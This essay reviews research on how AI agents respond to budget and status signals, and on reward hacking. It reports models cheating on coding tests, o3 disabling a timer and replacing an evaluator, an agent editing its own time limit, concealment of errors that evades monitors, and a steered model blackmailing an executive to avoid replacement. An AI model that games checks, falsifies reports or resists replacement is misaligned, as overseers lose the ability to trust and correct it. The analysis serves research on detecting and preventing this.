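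These are separate findings, and they do not show that a budget notice causes cheating by making the model desperate. The token example is a single session in which the model behaved well. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* recounts that the model reasoned at that point that it should be efficient and continue with the remaining tasks. In the cheating experiment, the researchers changed the activations directly and did not vary what the model was told about its budget. Testing whether a notice leads to cheating would mean giving agents the same tasks with and without one and counting how often they cheat.

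Anthropic also steered an early version of Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where the model was facing replacement and could blackmail an executive. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and that steering the opposite way lowered it to zero. They doubt that the model has emotions even in a functional sense, and think the directions are better described as learned representations of emotion concepts. The steering results don't depend on which description is right, because they concern the model's behaviour.

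Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, measured similar effects on cheating in open models. On one impossible coding task, steering Qwen3.6-27B away from desperation reduced cheating from 97% of runs to 64%. On another task, steering towards desperation raised cheating from 41% to 83%. The researchers also used stories about everyday work, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, to build a steering direction to represent a task going badly. Steering away from this direction by the same amount reduced cheating on the first task to 39%.

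They then tested what raises the "going badly" direction, using a message much like a status line. The message gave the number of times the model's fix had failed the tests and the number of seconds the test run had taken. The direction rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but did not rise comparably with the number of seconds. An error count may therefore put more pressure on a model than a count of seconds spent. However, the message included no limit, so the seconds were not a budget. Error counts also raise the separate problem of self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones.

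The size of these effects in ordinary use is uncertain. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues applied steering about ten times stronger than the natural rise before a model cheated, so they think natural changes explain only part of the cheating. Most honest runs also reached the level at which other runs cheated. Results in other models were mixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, steering away from the "going badly" direction reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but steering towards it had no clear effect. In Gemma-4-31B, steering changed the rate of cheating on one task but not on another.

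Suppressing the direction is an unsafe remedy. When the researchers doubled the steering strength, Qwen stopped cheating on the first task, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly claimed that failing tests had passed. The activity associated with pressure seems to overlap with the model's ability to detect that something has gone wrong. An agent that didn't react to its error count would be of little use, since it has to notice a failure before it can fix it.

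Pressure in the prompt seems to have a weaker effect than steering. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games that offered ways to cheat. Some prompts only asked the model to win, while others promised rewards and punishments or warned that the model would be replaced if it lost. The researchers also varied how firmly the prompt told the model to obey the rules. They describe both kinds of prompting as less effective than expected, although firmer instructions reduced cheating in all five models. None of the prompts mentioned a shortage of tokens.

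### A small test of telling the model

*Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* is an independent test that compared an explicit budget notice with a limit the model did not know about. The test used 250 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in both the Cognition report and Anthropic's study. Its five tasks included fixing bugs, renaming functions across 13 files and answering questions from documents that contradicted each other.

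In one condition, the prompt told the model that it had about 500 tokens left and should be efficient, and the model completed every task correctly. In another, software cut answers off at 250 tokens without telling the model, and only 56% were correct. The model had not shortened its answers to fit, and 82% of them broke off partway through.

This comparison doesn't show that a notice helps when a limit is enforced. Nothing enforced the 500-token budget, so the model that was told about a budget was also allowed more tokens than the model that wasn't. A fair test would apply the same cap to both models and tell only one about it. The scoring was also rough, because a program searched the text for expected patterns and could mark an answer correct even if the cap had cut it short.

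The control runs are a more informative comparison. They had plenty of room and no notice, so they differed from the 500-token condition mainly in what the model was told. They were also 100% correct, so the false reminder of scarcity did not reduce correctness, even in a model known for context anxiety. It did change how the model worked: on a task that asked for a plan followed by code, the plan was about 35% shorter relative to the code than in the control runs. Less planning did no measurable harm on short tasks that the model could already do perfectly, but an agent deep in a long repair might need the longer plan.

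## The case that agents will learn to manipulate the signals

An agent may learn to change a status signal instead of doing the work if it can change the signal and training rewards that change. This can happen even if the agent reads the signal correctly and does not react badly to pressure.

Deleting the failing tests tampers with the invoice agent's reward function, which computes the score, while writing "0 failed" into the results file tampers with the function's inputs. The agent could also write code that recognises the three tests and prints the dates they expect. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call this gaming rather than tampering, because the tests and the file still work as designed and the fault lies in what the tests reward.

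Input tampering is harder to detect than tampering with the reward function. A reward function is a program, so a developer can run it on any example or compare it with a saved copy. No comparable program connects the real state of the invoices to the contents of the results file, so the developer has to examine the repair itself to check the file.

Input tampering is less attractive when the agent itself relies on the reading. An agent that falsified its own token counter could no longer use it to decide when to stop. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears when the agent and the reward function use different observations. For example, an agent could keep an accurate history of its mistakes for its own use and send the developer a list that leaves some out.

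### When changing a signal pays

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues use diagrams with arrows from each variable to whatever it can affect. They prove that an agent can gain by influencing a signal only if the arrows form a path from the agent's decision, through the signal, to the reward.

If only the agent sees its token counter and nothing else depends on the figure, the counter can affect the reward only by changing what the agent does next. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent's only reason to influence a reading in such a case is to make it more informative. A false figure would lead the agent to worse decisions, so the agent has no direct incentive to falsify a signal that only informs it.

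An agent gains an incentive to manipulate a signal if the harness deducts reward for each error, pauses the run after five errors or withdraws the agent's permission to edit files when its confidence drops. The signal then affects the reward without going through the agent's own choices. A shutdown has this effect even if nobody deducts reward, because a stopped run can't earn the reward for finishing. An overseer who reads the signal and steps in creates the same incentive.

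These diagrams can rule an incentive out, but they cannot show that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. Everitt and colleagues also list as a limitation that the diagrams do not show an incentive's strength, so one worth a thousandth of the reward looks the same as one worth all of it. An agent may also never discover a form of tampering that would increase its reward.

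The diagrams are more useful for redesigning a system. In one example, a program recommends posts and earns reward for clicks, so it can gain by making users' opinions more extreme and their clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the users' original preferences, so that changing a user's opinions earns it nothing. A developer could similarly base the invoice agent's reward on the errors recorded in the harness's log instead of on the agent's own list.

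### The price of hiding three errors

Suppose the developer does use the agent's own list and deducts 0.2 from its reward for each error it reports. The agent has made three errors, so hiding them gains 0.6. If the developer catches the concealment with probability p and then imposes a penalty F, hiding the errors pays on average unless

p × F > 0.6.

With a penalty of 2, the chance of detection has to exceed 30%. If the developer also takes back the 0.6 whenever the agent is caught, the total loss is 2.6 and a chance of just over 23% is enough.

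Suppose an agent hides its errors in some training attempts, and the developer catches a fifth of those attempts. The attempts with hidden errors score 0.6 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2 more on average than honest ones, so reinforcement learning makes hiding more common even if the agent never does this calculation.

A fixed penalty also deters concealment least when an agent has the most errors to hide. An agent with ten errors gains 2 by concealing them, so a penalty of 2 would leave it no better off being honest, even if the developer caught every case.

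A monitor can fall well short of a 30% detection rate. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on tasks where the reward conflicted with the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but only answers that exceeded it earned a reward. A monitor model read the reasoning each model wrote before its answer and judged whether that model was pursuing some other aim. It flagged only 18% of the runs in which the model cheated. In the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, even when the answer was three times too long.

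At that rate, a penalty of 2 would amount to 0.36 on average, so an agent would still gain by hiding three errors. The penalty would have to exceed 3.33 to remove that gain. This is only a rough guide, because the models were not concealing errors and the monitor saw their reasoning but not their answers. A developer who compared the agent's list with the harness's record of failed commands should catch most omissions. But the harness does not record some mistakes, such as misunderstanding what the customer wanted, and for those the agent's account may be the only evidence.

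The detection rate can also fall as training goes on. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) against penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. Such a penalty discourages cheating in general, but it also favours cheating that the monitor misses.

Suppose the invoice agent can hide its errors crudely, with a 60% chance of being caught, or subtly, with a 10% chance. With a penalty of 2, crude hiding loses 0.6 on average compared with honesty, and subtle hiding gains 0.4. Training would eliminate the crude method and leave the subtle one. A developer who had measured detection at the start, when most hiding was crude, would think the penalty was large enough. METR prefers to use detected cheating to find and fix the flaw in the scoring, without punishing the model.

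### Timers and limits that agents changed

In the early study *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit, beginning with flattery and ending with altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then tested it on a task where it could edit the code that calculated its reward, and it did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts. The experiment showed that a model trained to exploit earlier tasks can go on to tamper with its reward, but left open whether ordinary training would produce this behavior.

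Later evidence suggests that it can. METR's report describes several ways that o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, cheated on tasks. In one task, the model had to write a fast program for a graphics chip and was scored partly on the program's running time. Its program disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the calculation appeared to take almost no time. The program also found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out. Interfering with the timer was input tampering, because the scoring procedure stayed the same but received a false duration. In another task, the model tampered with the reward function by replacing the evaluator with one that always reported success.

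These tests gave the model no reward for its scores. METR infers that the model had learned to cheat during training, in settings that resembled the tests. When METR asked the model whether its plan for the timing task matched the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times.

Instructions did not solve the problem. METR ran another task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often the model's first response included a plan to cheat. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeats these results. A difference of three runs out of 20 is too small to show that the request made cheating plans more common, but there was no sign that it helped.

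o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and in roughly 30% of runs on another. In the second set, the model could see the whole scoring function, which METR thinks may have given it the idea of bypassing the function and made that easier to do. Those tasks were also harder and used a different harness, so the visible scoring code may not explain the whole difference. If the visible code did contribute, showing an agent the code that produces a status figure adds a risk beyond showing the figure alone.

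People also did some of these tasks, and were paid more for better scores. METR knows of only one case in which a person cheated the way the models did, but a few people failed to start their clocks on time. METR notes that people had easier ways to cheat than the models had, so it is hard to compare their lower rate of elaborate cheating with the models' rate.

An agent may also change a limit without having learned to tamper. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes an automated research system that Sakana AI developed with university researchers. When experiments ran past the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making them faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one run the system changed the limit from two hours to four.

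Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes a sceptical reading by Jimmy Koppel, who had studied the system closely. The system's coding tool showed a language model an error and asked for a fix. If the error was that the program had run out of time, removing the limit was an obvious fix, and the developers had done nothing to prevent it. This is a good reason not to describe the edit as an attempt to get more resources. The system also used existing language models without training them on the results, so the case is not evidence of learned reward tampering. It does show that a time limit may not hold if the agent can edit the file that contains it.

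### Telling a broken signal from a changed world

If signals can be wrong, an agent that relies on them has to decide when to believe them. Suppose the invoice agent's count of failed tests jumps from 0 to 3. The agent's last edit may have broken the code, or the counter may be faulty.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes the general problem by giving every state a true reward and an observed reward, with a corruption function that turns the first into the second. In the paper's example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward. The true reward for standing there is low, but the robot sees only the observed reward.

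One proof shows that no strategy can be reliably good if there is no limit on how the reward signal can be corrupted. A strategy's regret is the amount of true reward it loses compared with the best strategy for the world it is in. Every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which a true reward of r, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − r. The corruption function also changes, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and more experience cannot help it work out which one it is in. If it earns a true reward of 70 over 100 steps in one world, it earns 30 in the other.

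The remedy is information that does not come through the suspect channel, and some limit on what the corruption can do. Some states might be known to be safe, for example because the developers have checked the rewards there.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested whether language models can use such information. In each round of the game, one of two options pays a point, and a reporter announces the result. After the fourth round, the payouts may swap, the reporter may start stating the opposite of every result, or both, or neither. An honest reporter describing swapped payouts produces the same reports as a lying reporter describing unchanged ones.

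The model also receives one verified record, which gives the true result of round 5 or 6 next to what the reporter said. This is enough to determine the answer, because the rules state that a reporter who starts lying lies in every later round. The model must answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Situation | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
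|---|---|---|---|
| Payouts unchanged, reporter honest | 84% | 62% | 74% |
| Payouts swapped, reporter honest | 76% | 42% | 52% |
| Payouts unchanged, reporter lying | 93% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Payouts swapped, reporter lying | 94% | 100% | 99.6% |

The models caught almost every liar but often accused honest reporters. The two larger models had false accusation rates of 38%, 58%, 26% and 48% across four results, but Nik Khah discounts all but the first because the others failed checks he had set in advance. The first check required a model to answer correctly at least 90% of the time when the prompt stated the answer. With swapped payouts and an honest reporter, both models failed it (Qwen scored 89% and Llama 74%). The second check required a model to score no higher on a test than on an easier version, which included both the answer and the record in the prompt. Llama failed this check with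 unchanged payouts and an honest reporter, scoring 74% with the record alone and 71% on the easier version.

The remaining result is that the larger Qwen model accused honest reporters 38% of the time when payouts were unchanged. It answered all of these questions correctly when the prompt stated the answer, so it could read the task. The smaller Qwen model also passed both checks and accused honest reporters less often (16% and 24%).

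Irrelevant details affected the verdicts. With unchanged payouts and an honest reporter, the larger Qwen model was 35 percentage points less accurate when the record covered round 6 instead of round 5. Both Qwen models also usually trusted a reporter they had correctly identified as a liar. In separate prompts about the same histories, they followed its report on a new pair of options more than 80% of the time.

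All three models date from 2024, and newer ones that can reason before answering may do better. The experiment gave no model a chance to tamper, so it measures how well models detect a false signal, not whether they would create one.

False accusations change the earlier calculation because they also penalise honest agents. If f is the chance of accusing an honest agent, the condition for deterrence becomes (p − f) × F > 0.6. With a penalty of 2, a checker that wrongly accused 38% of honest agents would have to catch more than 68% of concealments, instead of 30%, to deter concealment.

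### Signals outside the agent's reach

Developers have a good reply to much of this argument, because software outside the agent's reach computes most of the signals in use. Anthropic's service produces the countdown for its task budgets, and the platform in Avilla's guide checks spending between requests. The invoice agent can edit files in its project, but it cannot write to either counter. It can lower its recorded usage only by using less, which is what the developer wants.

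The reply fails if the measuring software runs somewhere the agent can change it, as METR's timer did. Developers can also be wrong about what an agent can change. Dharna and colleagues give an example from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The evaluator compared each program's output with a stored correct answer. FunSearch produced a program that found the stored answer in the computer's memory and changed that answer to make the task easier.

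The reply also fails if the signal depends on the agent's own words, because restricting access to files doesn't stop an agent from misstating its confidence or leaving an error off a list. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem in ACES, a system in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. It was meant to collect puzzles for every combination of skills. The first model began adding comments that falsely described its simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second copied those descriptions into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

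A probe reads the agent's activations rather than its words, but if developers train the model on the probe's readings, the training can change those activations.

An agent that cannot edit a counter may still be able to change what it measures. The invoice agent could reduce its count of failed tests by running fewer tests, or its count of error messages by writing code that suppresses them. Protecting the counter would not prevent this gaming. The developer could instead have the harness run a fixed set of tests and report how many ran as well as how many failed.

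An agent's access can also expand after the developer has checked it. If the developer later asks the invoice agent to fix a bug in its own harness, the agent gains access to the code that counts its tokens and stops its runs.

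## Do agents spend better when they see their remaining budget?

Developers can tell an agent how much of its budget is left, reward it during training for staying within the limit, or use software to stop it at the limit. Many experiments combine these methods, so a better result doesn't show which of them helped. To measure only the effect of seeing the budget, researchers need to compare two agents with the same training and the same hard cap, only one of which is shown its budget.

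### The Budget Tracker

In November 2025, Liu and colleagues compared web-search agents with and without a running count of their remaining budget. For each question, an agent could make 100 searches and open 100 web pages, and the harness ended the run if either allowance ran out. The count came from the Budget Tracker, which adds a status block after every tool result. After 14 searches and one opened page, for example, the block would show 86 searches and 99 pages remaining.

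The tracker also gives the agent a guideline at the start of the run, with advice for each budget level:

| Budget left | Searches per step | Pages opened per step |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 varied queries | up to 2 or 3 |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 refined queries | 1 or 2 |
| 10% to 30% | 1 focused query | at most 1 |
| Under 10% | 1, only if essential | 1 instead of a search, only if essential |

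The researchers tested three models on three sets of questions that require searching: BrowseComp (1,266 questions), BrowseComp-ZH (289 questions in Chinese) and HLE-Search (200 questions). The next table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the tracker. Each figure is the average of three runs, followed by the spread across those runs.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
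|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 ± 1.2 → 14.6 ± 1.2 | 31.5 ± 1.5 → 32.9 ± 0.5 | 20.5 ± 0.5 → 21.8 ± 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 ± 0.5 → 10.7 ± 0.2 | 26.5 ± 0.7 → 28.7 ± 1.7 | 14.7 ± 1.1 → 17.3 ± 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 ± 0.6 → 14.0 ± 0.5 | 29.1 ± 1.7 → 31.1 ± 1.2 | 20.5 ± 0.5 → 23.0 ± 0.5 |

The gains range from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, and some are hard to distinguish from the variation between runs. If the spread is a standard deviation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's two-point gain on BrowseComp is about twice its standard error, which is only suggestive with three runs. The nine comparisons are more convincing together because all of them favour the tracker. If the tracker had no effect, that would happen by chance about one time in 512, so the effect is probably real but small.

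The control agent also lacked the guideline, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the numbers. The guideline's advice to try several varied queries at once might improve a search even without a budget.

### Spending less, or spending better?

Liu and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp with a much tighter cap. The table gives averages per question.

| Cap on each tool | Tracker | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Cost |
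|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | no | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| 10 | yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

The agent with ten calls per tool and the tracker was as accurate as the agent with a hundred calls and no tracker, and it cost 31% less. The saving came from the tighter cap, which on its own cut the cost by 4.7 cents and accuracy by 2.3 points. Showing the agent its budget with the tracker then raised accuracy by 2.5 points. It also raised the cost by 1.6 cents, partly because the agent opened nearly twice as many pages, which contain details that search results leave out.

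The effect was much larger in programming. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software projects. With a cap of 50 tool calls, the tracker raised the share of tasks solved from 36.8% to 55.4%, although the agent averaged about 46 calls with or without it. With a cap of 70, the share rose from 63.0% to 70.0%.

A likely explanation is that the cap cut off many of the uninformed agent's runs before it had finished a repair, while the informed agent could finish in time. In the web-search test, by contrast, none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs without the tracker reached the limit of 100. This suggests telling an agent its budget helps most when the cap would otherwise interrupt its work.

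In a third test, on 114 customer-service tasks with a cap of 50 tool calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer than seven calls on average with or without the tracker. The tracker still raised its success rate from 59.0% to 63.2%, and the share of tasks it solved in all four attempts from 26.3% to 36.0%. Better rationing is unlikely to explain these gains, since the agent stayed far below its cap on average. The added instructions may have made it work more carefully.

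### What BATS adds

BATS, a fuller system by the same researchers, adds planning and checking to the tracker. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into broad ones, which help it find candidate answers, and narrow ones, which help it check them. It then keeps a branching checklist of completed, failed and pending steps, and adjusts how widely it explores based on the remaining budget.

When the agent proposes an answer, BATS uses a separate prompt to check it against every condition in the question. If all the conditions hold, BATS records the answer. If some are still unchecked but the approach is promising and enough budget remains, the agent continues. Otherwise it abandons the approach and starts again with a summary of what went wrong. BATS keeps making new attempts until a tool's budget runs out, and then another model chooses among the verified answers.

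With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, almost twice the plain agent's 12.6%. The results for partial versions show where the 12-point gain came from:

| Version | Correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 12.6% | |
| With the tracker | 14.6% | 2.0 |
| With planning and checking, stopping at the first verified answer | 18.7% | 4.1 |
| With new attempts until the budget runs out | 24.6% | 5.9 |

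Seeing the budget therefore accounts for about a sixth of the gain, and repeated attempts for about half. With these attempts, BATS averaged 87 searches and cost about $1.10 per question, eleven times as much as the plain agent.

A fairer comparison gives the plain agent the same number of calls and lets it take a majority vote over repeated attempts. BATS still did better at every budget on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions. On the Chinese questions, a version of BATS that stopped at the first verified answer reached 37% accuracy for about $0.23 per question, while majority voting needed more than $0.50 to match that.

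Liu and colleagues also removed the planning and checking modules one at a time from the version that stops at the first verified answer. On BrowseComp, accuracy fell from 18.7% to 17.0% without planning and to 15.4% without checking. On the Chinese questions, it fell from 39.1% to 34.6% without planning and to 37.7% without checking, so planning mattered more there. None of these tests removed the budget figures while keeping the modules, so planning and checking might help just as much without the figures.

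### Training an agent to respect its budget

An agent can see its budget and still not adapt to it, but training may correct that. Lamb and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, an agent carries out everyday requests by writing Python code that operates simulated apps, and its budget limits steps, calls to the apps or generated tokens. In BabyAI, an agent moves through a grid and handles objects by issuing text commands, and its budget limits turns. The researchers trained a separate agent for each kind of budget.

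Every agent saw its total and remaining budget throughout, along with advice on saving the budgeted resource. The agents differed in how training scored overspending. Suppose the invoice agent has an advisory budget of 100,000 tokens but uses 150,000, or 1.5 times its budget. The table shows its score under four of the reward rules and under a control rule based only on success. The last column gives each rule's average shortfall from the best rule at each budget, measured in tasks solved within budget, across eight combinations of model, environment and resource.

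| Reward rule | Bug fixed, 150,000 tokens | Bug not fixed, 150,000 tokens | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 1 | 0 | not ranked |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 3.3 points |
| Gate-Neg | −1 | −1 | 6.0 points |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.8 points |
| Dual | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.9 points |

All five rules score a run that stays within budget 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Of the two rules described earlier, Gate scores every overspending run 0 and Gate-Neg scores it −1.

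Sigmoid-Gate makes the penalty grow with the overspending. If c is the amount spent divided by the budget, and R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, an overspending run scores

R + 1 − 2σ(2(c − 1)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

With c = 1.5, σ(1) is 0.73, so the penalty is 0.46. A run that exceeded its budget by only 10% would lose 0.10.

Dual subtracts two penalties. The first is half the relative overspend, up to a maximum of 0.5, which is 0.25 for this run. The second applies to any overspend, regardless of size. It starts at zero and can rise to 0.5. Training adjusts it separately for each budget, raising it when more than 5% of the runs at that budget overspend and lowering it when fewer do. For the larger model, if 55% of runs overspent, each update would add 0.06 × (0.55 − 0.05) = 0.03, so the second penalty would reach its maximum after 17 of the 120 updates.

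Penalties that depend on the size of the overspend help because training compares attempts with each other. The agent makes eight attempts at the same task with the same budget, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight fail and overspend, which can easily happen early in training with a tight budget, Gate scores them all 0 and Gate-Neg scores them all −1, so training has nothing to reinforce. Sigmoid-Gate and Dual still score an attempt that used 110,000 tokens higher than one that used 150,000.

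Gate-Neg agents generally stayed within budget most often, but they solved fewer tasks. Lamb and colleagues think the penalty may have made them too hesitant near their limit.

The ranking of the best rules is uncertain because the researchers trained most agents only once. When they repeated the training three times with one of the weaker rules, the results differed by about ten points at some budgets, so a difference of less than a point between Dual, Gate and Sigmoid-Gate means little. Gate's good result is still useful to developers because Gate is much simpler than the other two.

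### Separating telling, training and stopping

The agent rewarded only for success read the same budget figures and advice as the others, so it helps separate the effect of seeing a budget from the effect of being trained to keep to it. It spent similar amounts whatever its budget. Agents trained with the better budget-based rewards solved more tasks within budget and overran less often than this control, although some of those trained with weaker ones did not always beat it. The differences were smaller when budgets were generous.

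In AppWorld, training changed how agents responded to the same instructions. Under a step budget, one block of code counts as one step no matter how many app calls it makes, and the instructions advised every agent to combine calls. The control agent made about one call per step at every budget. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 calls per step with a 10-step budget and 1.5 to 1.6 with a 32-step budget.

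This is weaker evidence against showing agents their budget than it seems, because the control agent's training included budgets that had no consequences, which may have taught it to ignore them. A model without that training might respond to them more. The untrained models did badly in this test, though. Even with 36 steps, the largest step budget, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 37% of tasks within budget and the 4-billion-parameter model solved 19%. With token budgets, the larger model stayed within the limit in fewer than half of its runs. But every untrained model saw its budget, so we can't tell from these results whether seeing it helped or hurt.

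Lamb and colleagues also compared training that stops the agent at its budget limit with Gate, which lets it overspend. Both reward only success within budget, but the stopped agents had an average shortfall of 7.6 points, against 3.3 for those trained with Gate. A likely reason is that an agent stopped at its limit gets no training on actions past it. Under Gate, the agent carries on, and if another attempt at the task succeeded within budget, training discourages the whole overspent run, including the actions past the limit. Stopping takes less compute, however, because the agent doesn't generate the extra steps.

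The learned behaviour carried over to budgets the agents had not seen in training. The researchers trained the larger model with step budgets from 10 to 29 and tested it with budgets from 4 to 36. The behaviour also carried over to 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some with unfamiliar apps, and to 3,116 tasks from ASTRA, a separate test for personal assistants. On both, the better of the budget-trained agents generally solved more tasks within budget than the control. The researchers had adapted ASTRA to use the same Python interface as AppWorld, so it was not an entirely new environment.

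The agents adapted less to budgets for app calls. They made many more calls on hard tasks, but a larger allowance changed the number only slightly. No reward rule kept every run within budget, so Lamb and colleagues advise developers with a strict limit to also enforce it with a cutoff.

### Claude's countdowns

Anthropic's task budgets, in beta on most of its recent models, show an agent how many tokens remain for a whole job. The developer sets the total, which must be at least 20,000. Anthropic illustrates the counting with an agent that has a budget of 100,000 tokens to search a codebase for security problems and makes three requests to the model.

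| Request | What counts | Tokens counted | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 for reasoning and a tool call | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 for the tool's result, 4,000 for reasoning and another call | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 for the second result, 6,000 for the final report | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The developer's program resends the whole conversation with each request, but the countdown includes each part only once.

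The count can go wrong if the developer's program replaces old messages with a summary, because Anthropic's server can then no longer count what those messages used. The program has to supply the remaining budget itself. It should subtract only what the removed messages used, because the server already counts those still in the conversation. If it subtracts both, it will report less budget than the model has.

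The budget is advisory, so the model can overrun it to finish an action. The countdown is meant to let the model report its findings before the budget runs out, whereas a hard cap could stop it mid-sentence. A separate setting enforces a limit on the tokens the model generates, but only within each request, so an agent that makes 20 requests with a cap of 10,000 tokens each could still generate 200,000.

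Anthropic recommends that developers measure how many tokens their jobs use without a budget, then start with a budget large enough for 99% of those jobs. Such a budget would seldom force the agent to use fewer tokens, so developers have to lower it to see how the model behaves when tokens are limited. The documentation gives no data on how closely the models keep to their budgets or whether the countdown improves their work.

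An older feature, context awareness, shows the model how much space is left in its context window, rather than how much remains of an allowance for the job. It began with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's October 2025 documentation page *Understanding the context window*, both models were trained to use this count. The model receives the size of its window at the start, usually 200,000 tokens, and the number of tokens used and remaining after each tool call.

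Cognition reported context anxiety in the same model, Sonnet 4.5. If Cognition's agent received these updates, it underestimated its remaining space even with an accurate count. Cognition's remedy, enabling a million-token window, would also have raised the total that the model read from 200,000 to a million.

By late 2026, Anthropic still supplied these counts automatically to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, but not to newer models such as Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Developers can instead choose to show the newer models a countdown by giving them a task budget. Anthropic does not explain the change.

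### Planners outside the model

A developer can also give the budget to software that decides what the agent does next, so that the agent doesn't have to respond well to the figure itself.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, tested agents on tasks where each tool had a price. Agents that saw their remaining money after every call still often overspent, mainly by repeating failed calls and exploring without progress. Stronger reasoning models kept to the budget better, but they were so cautious that they solved far fewer tasks than the budget allowed.

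INTENT is a planner that checks each paid call before the agent makes it. It simulates the rest of the agent's plan as if every call worked, estimates each call's chance of working, and divides each call's price by that chance to allow for retries. Suppose the agent has 40 cents left and plans a 5-cent call that works half the time and a 20-cent call that works 80% of the time. The expected cost is 5/0.5 + 20/0.8 = 35 cents, so INTENT allows the first call. If the 5-cent call worked only a quarter of the time, the expected cost would be 45 cents. INTENT would then block the call and show the agent the simulated plan so that it could choose a cheaper one.

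The developer can make INTENT more or less cautious by multiplying the estimate by a constant. Whatever the constant, INTENT never allows a call that costs more than the agent has left, so it also works as a hard cap on spending.

In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the planner manages a search instead of vetoing calls. The researchers criticise BATS for relying on the model to regulate its own spending. Their system keeps several partial lines of research open and has the model score the progress of each. Software then chooses which to continue, with a probability proportional to V^(1/r), where V is the score and r is the fraction of the budget left. Suppose two lines score 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget, the system continues the better one two thirds of the time. With a quarter left, it raises the scores to the fourth power and continues the better one 94%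 of the time.

On four sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, GPT-OSS-20B with this system answered an average of 33.8% exactly correctly using 5 tool calls. Repeated attempts with a majority vote needed 20 calls to reach 33.4%. With 10 calls, the system scored 38.8%, but only 30.9% without the budget in its formula. Budget information therefore helped when software applied it by a fixed rule. The experiment did not include an agent that managed the same budget itself, so it doesn't show that the rule works better than telling the agent its budget.

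Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, did make that comparison with more capable models. The agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that they could run but not read. Every agent saw how many model calls it had used and how many remained. With 1,200 calls available, a GPT-5.5 agent that made its own decisions used only about 18% of them. It scored about 64% whether it had 400 calls or 1,200.

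The researchers then put a separate controller, run by the same model, in charge of the workers. The controller reviews progress, proposes several next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and assigns the chosen work. It hides the budget from the stage that proposes steps, so that this stage still considers promising ideas that would use much of the budget. With this controller, GPT-5.5's score rose from 64.1% with 400 calls to 71.5% with 1,200.

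Using more of the budget accounted for only part of the improvement. Without the controller, Claude Opus 4.8 increased its calls from 376 to 768 as its allowance grew, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. The controller also gave the agent a more compact record of its progress and more structured decisions, but Dahal and colleagues did not test these changes separately from the budget assessment.

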